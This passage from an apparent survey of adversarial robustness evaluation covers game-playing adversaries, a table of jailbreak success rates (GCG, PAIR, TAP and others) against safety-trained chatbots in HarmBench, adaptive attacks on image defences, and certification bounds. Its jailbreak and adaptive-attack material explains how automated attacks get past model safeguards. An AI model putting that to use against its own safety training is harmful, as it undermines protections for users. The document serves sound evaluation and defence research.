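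After further training against the frozen victim, the adversary from the training sequence was more successful at high search than the new adversaries. It had also used at least three times as much training compute, so its advantage may come from the extra compute rather than its earlier experience. Either way, evaluators should continue training the old adversary against the final model as well as starting new ones.

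An adversary can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to the victim's strength. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did relatively poorly against its victim, which made that victim look robust. The last adversary beat all three victims, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, much like Wang and Yu's generator.

KataGo's developer had meanwhile added positions from the original attack to the program's regular training. The updated program resisted the original adversary well, but an adversary is no longer a fair test once its games are in the training data. A newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. After the developer added positions from that adversary too, another won 75% against the May 2024 version.

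### Language models

An attack on a chatbot is text intended to make it comply with a harmful request, and a common measure is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients. They updated a pool of 180 attack texts with GCG as the model trained, so the attacks changed along with the model.

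The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, and Llama 2 13B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. Lower success rates mean a safer model:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (R2D2's training adversary) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 6.0% |
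| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 15.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 14.2% |

GCG's success rate was 92% lower against R2D2 than against Zephyr, but TAP's was only 9% lower. R2D2 would look much safer than Llama 2 13B Chat if measured with GCG, but less safe if measured with PAIR or TAP.

For the GCG test, Mazeika and colleagues ran the attack again on the finished model rather than reusing the texts from training, and it still failed to find effective texts. Rerunning a training attack therefore avoids outdated examples, but it does not fix the problem that the model was trained to make that attack fail.

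AutoPrompt was no better as a check, because it also uses gradients to search for text. PAIR and TAP instead use a second language model to write and revise the attacks. A useful held-out attack must come from a different family than the training attack. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks, which would leave evaluators with fewer families to hold out.

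### A hold-out protocol

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors with the following procedure:

1. **Record every training adversary.** The list should include saved generators and any attack that developers used to choose settings or final weights, even if the model never trained on its examples.
2. **Hold out whole families.** If the model trained on PGD, a version with more steps is not a held-out attack. A label-only attack would be. For a generator-trained model, per-input attacks form a separate family.
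3. **Freeze the model and retrain the learned attackers.** Start several new generators from different random weights, and continue training the old one. Saved classifiers and generators can provide further attacks at little cost.
4. **Give each model equal effort.** This means the same queries, restarts, attacker training compute and time for tuning, as well as the same rule for when to stop. A generator that stops early on one model can make that model look robust.
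5. **Combine all the results input by input.** The training adversary stays in the pool, but its own result should also appear separately.

Developers should not see the held-out results until they have finished the model. If they use those results to improve it, the attacks become part of development, and the next version needs a new held-out family. An attack may also need different settings to work well on each model, so running the same program on all of them does not ensure equal effort. The fairest approach is to fix the tuning budget in advance and let the evaluator use it differently on each model.

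## Checking how far the estimate lies above the truth

An attack from a different family than the training adversary can still fail because of its own faults, such as incorrect gradients or steps that are too short. These faults raise the estimated robustness without changing the model. To find them, evaluators can look for results that a sound attack would not produce, or run the attack on a model with a known weakness. A lower bound on the minimal distance, where available, limits how far the estimate can lie above the truth.

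### Warning signs in the results

| Warning sign | Why it points to a fault | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds where an iterative attack fails | An iterative attack can reach every point that a single step can | Steps too short to use the whole budget, or misleading gradients |
| A label-only attack beats a gradient attack on the same input | The gradient attack has more information | Masked gradients |
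| Success falls, or stays flat over a wide range, as the budget grows | Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one | Step sizes that don't suit the budget, or a model that recognises the attack's pattern |
| An unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | Zero gradients, or a search stuck in a flat region |
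| Doubling the iterations still lowers accuracy | The attack has not converged | Too few steps, or steps that are too short |

When a one-step or label-only attack succeeds on inputs where a stronger attack failed, the per-input minimum already corrects the estimate for those inputs. But the fault that stopped the stronger attack probably also affects inputs where no attack in the pool succeeded. The evaluator should therefore repair the stronger attack and run it again. RobustBench automatically flags a model if Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that this flag can miss faulty evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

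Developers sometimes misread these signs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence that combines several networks into an error-correcting code. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image solid grey. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although a sound attack would have reduced accuracy to random guessing. Their attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain and switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five random starts, and keeping any success along the way, lowered accuracy to below 5%.

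Results can also contradict what people know about the data. One paper reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST for a defence that filters images before classifying them, when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. Once evaluators included the filter in the gradient computation, the median attack needed to change 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended model.

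The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a system that learns to spot abnormal images from a few examples. FGSM was the weakest attack on every dataset, which the paper presents as evidence against gradient masking. But the paper compared only gradient attacks, and masking could have weakened all of them. On one of the three datasets, an attack fitted to the defence was slightly weaker than ordinary 20-step PGD. The fitted attack must have missed perturbations that PGD found, so the minimum over both would be a better estimate than either.

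### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image x:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the budget around x, and others exactly at its edge.
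3. Train a new last layer that gives x and the inner points one label and the edge points another. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original evaluation's attack on this two-class model, starting from x.

Every edge point is an adversarial example for x, so a sufficiently strong attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues require a success rate of 95% to pass the test. They leave most of the network unchanged and rescale the new layer's outputs to the range of the original scores, so a fault such as a saturated softmax or a misleading gradient is likely to affect the altered model too.

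The test must also be hard enough that the attack finds the planted examples more often than random sampling does. Otherwise, passing means little. Moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder by shrinking the region that counts as adversarial. On one defence, the success rates of PGD and Auto-PGD fell as the test became harder, while FAB still succeeded every time. Accuracy on the real defence fits this pattern, at 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB.

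Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two themselves, after the test had pointed to their weak evaluations:

- **A defence trained under the guidance of a teacher model.** The original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
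- **A defence that rejects suspicious inputs.** The original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image scored 99% on the test and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the altered model is always right before the attack. In the other, random sampling already succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy.

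A failed test shows that a defence's evaluation gives little reason to trust the defence, but it does not prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences they were aimed at. A stronger attack might lower accuracy on those defences further.

### Indicators of attack failure

A planted example can reveal that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues look for the cause by recording what happens while a gradient attack runs. They define six indicators:

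- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero, or the computation returns an error.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by an average of at least 10% at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001.
- **Silent success:** the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps.
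- **Transfer failure:** the result fools the simplified model used to compute gradients, but not the full defence.
- **Unconstrained attack failure:** the attack fails even without a budget.

An attack with the silent success fault can find an adversarial example and then fail to return it. Saving the best point found is an easy fix, yet Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found the fault in the PGD code of all four of the most widely used Python attack libraries, including Foolbox.

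They tested the indicators on seven defences with 100 images each, and repaired each attack according to the faults they found:

| Defence | Accuracy in original evaluation | Faults found | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
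| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| Detector that probes the input | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Detector with a rejection class | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

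The indicators showed no faults in two evaluations that the researchers considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. On the k-winners-take-all network, two indicators still showed faults after the repair, so the 9% estimate was probably too high.

The indicators flagged all seven faulty evaluations, and the planted test flagged 11 of 13. Neither figure measures how common faulty evaluations are. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues chose their seven defences because earlier work had shown the evaluations to be wrong, and most of the defences in the planted test also had a known break.

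They then ran Auto-PGD on six more robust models, most of them from RobustBench. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size, so they call these evaluations unreliable. However, they did not show that a repaired attack would lower the accuracy of any of these models. The failures are a good reason to test the models further, but they give no estimate of how far the scores are from the truth.

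### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs or tunes for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but the paper's attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence using only known techniques, applied more effectively.

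The ensemble diversity defence, for example, trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their probabilities over different wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Two other results looked suspicious. The defence outperformed a leading adversarially trained model, and the basic iterative method tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting points.

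The original PGD attack had taken ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long. It could use the full budget only if every step moved a pixel in the same direction. The evaluators changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
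| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no difference, so the attack would have passed the doubling test at that point, but the estimate was still 10 points too high. Once an attack has converged, more steps of the same kind will not help, but a restart or a different attack still might.

Other defences required a new way of computing gradients. The k-winners-take-all network's output jumps so easily that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding region. The evaluators averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. This lowered accuracy from the reported 13.1% to zero on the ordinary version and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained version. The defence had therefore made adversarial training much less effective.

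A third defence had to be attacked with a new objective. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's scores change in an unusual way. It can detect PGD examples because the model classifies them with unusually high confidence, and it can detect examples from attacks that minimise the perturbation because they lie so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. The evaluators used PGD to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, which reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% its developers had reported to 17%. When the evaluators also averaged the new objective over random noise, the detector caught none of the attacks.

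The study concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Automatic checks can still help locate faults in an attack. For example, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues' indicators found faults in the original attack on the ensemble diversity defence, including incomplete optimisation.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

A defence from 2024 shows what can happen when developers rely on a standard attack pool. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Separate classifiers use the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers.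 For each class, it then uses an adjusted score below the highest, such as the third highest, so that one fooled layer cannot decide the result.

They reported that, without adversarial training, their model reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the best on RobustBench. They also noted that perturbations computed on the model resembled the target class, which they thought was a sign of real robustness.

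*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* examines models trained with the released code. With the random noise switched on, plots of the loss were full of spikes, which became much smoother when the noise was fixed or averaged. The original attack also found a planted adversarial example only 60% of the time. The evaluators then built a stronger attack in stages, testing it on 100 images per dataset:

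| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, transferred to the full defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similarly adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

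The largest drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average while computing the perturbation. An attacker can always do this, because the attack succeeds if the full defence misclassifies the finished image. AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by at least 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but that is far too little to explain the gap. Many of the successful perturbations still looked like the target class, so this resemblance is not a reliable sign of robustness.

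*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents a serious error in the first version of this evaluation. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its perturbation from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total perturbation could therefore grow by 8/255 per round, up to 160/255, so the near-zero accuracy in that version was not a valid upper bound for the stated budget. The evaluators acknowledged and corrected the bug, and the table above gives their corrected figures. They now save the final images and test them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for any evaluation.

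Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence and measured preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The two results are compatible because the models differ, and both are far below the original 48%. When he showed a lecture audience two successful adversarial images with a short list of labels, they chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are little evidence, but if a perturbation changes what people see, the problem is the budget rather than the attack.

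### Further cases from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a similar fault in earlier evaluations of purification defences, which use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it. Those evaluations computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion model's many steps. A tool called DiffBreak now computes them correctly. According to the review, no single test procedure yet covers all of deterministic models, randomised models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

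*TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports defences that fail only under adaptive attack in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents before it answers. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same problem in privacy research. Researchers had used fixed attacks and settings to test defences against model inversion, which tries to reconstruct a model's training data. Some defences had seemed to escape a trade-off between privacy and adversarial robustness, but they fitted it much better under adapted attacks.

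### Bounding the distance from below

These checks can reveal that an estimate is too high, but not that it is close to the truth. To show that, an evaluator needs a lower bound, usually called a certificate, which proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance. The true minimal distance then lies between that distance and the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the model's score can fall. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin f(x), and M is the largest L1 norm of the margin's gradient anywhere within an L-infinity distance r of x. No perturbation of size r can lower the margin by more than M × r, so the label cannot change if

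M × r < f(x)

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer. Finding M exactly is hard, so the method solves an easier problem whose answer is never smaller than M. This keeps the certificate valid but can make it loose.

The parabola example shows how loose the certificate can be. The score at the input (0.6, 0.3) is 0.25, and the gradient at any point is (20(x₁ − 0.5), 1). The steepest point within distance r of the input is at x₁ = 0.6 + r, where the gradient's L1 norm is 3 + 20r. The condition r(3 + 20r) < 0.25 holds for r up to about 0.06. PGD followed by binary search had found an adversarial example at 0.156, so the true distance lies between about 0.06 and 0.156. It is 0.15, close to the upper end. The certificate is loose because it is calculated as if the score could fall at the steepest rate everywhere, although moving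 towards the steepest point raises the score.

Certificates also bound robust accuracy. Suppose that at some budget, the model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 images, with or without an attack, and certificates prove that another 350 are robust. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, with 250 images undecided. Better attacks would lower the upper bound, and better certificates would raise the lower one.

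### How large the measured gaps are

An exact solver can remove the gap between the estimate and the truth, but only for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues applied the Reluplex solver to a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They started from the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and ran a binary search over distances. At each distance, the solver either found an adversarial example within that distance or proved that none existed. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 targeted attacks per network and norm.

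Under L-infinity, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. The true distance was smaller by an average of about 12% per case, but by 30% or 40% in many cases. In those cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and reached a local minimum, and random starting steps did not help much. The 12% applies only to the finished cases, since the gaps in the others could be larger or smaller.

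In the same experiment, adversarial training on an iterative attack raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, over the 35 cases that the solver finished for both the trained and the ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack overstated the distance by about as much on the trained network as on the ordinary one, so the training had made the network more robust instead of only making the attack fail. But in seven of the 35 cases, the true distance was smaller for the trained network than for the ordinary one, by an average of 12.8%.

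A pool of attacks can come closer to the true distance. In 2023, Marro and Lombardi compared the minimum over seven attacks with exact distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The minimum was too high by an average of 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the networks. The attack distances also explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances, so an evaluator could use them to correct estimates for similar networks. This relationship would not hold for a defence that masks gradients.

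A small average error in distance can matter for robust accuracy, because many images may lie just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver and found that PGD had overstated one digit classifier's robust accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points.

The range can be much wider when only a loose certificate is available. For Schott and colleagues' ABS model, the lower bound on the mean L2 distance was 0.690, less than a third of the median of 2.3 from their attacks, although a mean and a median are not directly comparable.

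For larger networks, the width of the range often depends more on the certificate than on the attacks. Siedel and colleagues estimated distances with both attacks and certification in 2024 and found that certification fell short of expectations. Even in the 2026 verification competition, the budget for the small vision transformers was only an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. An evaluator of a large model can instead apply the same defence to a network small enough for an exact solver, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues did with adversarial training. A defence that fails on the small network will probably fail on the large model too, but success there does not guarantee success on the large model.
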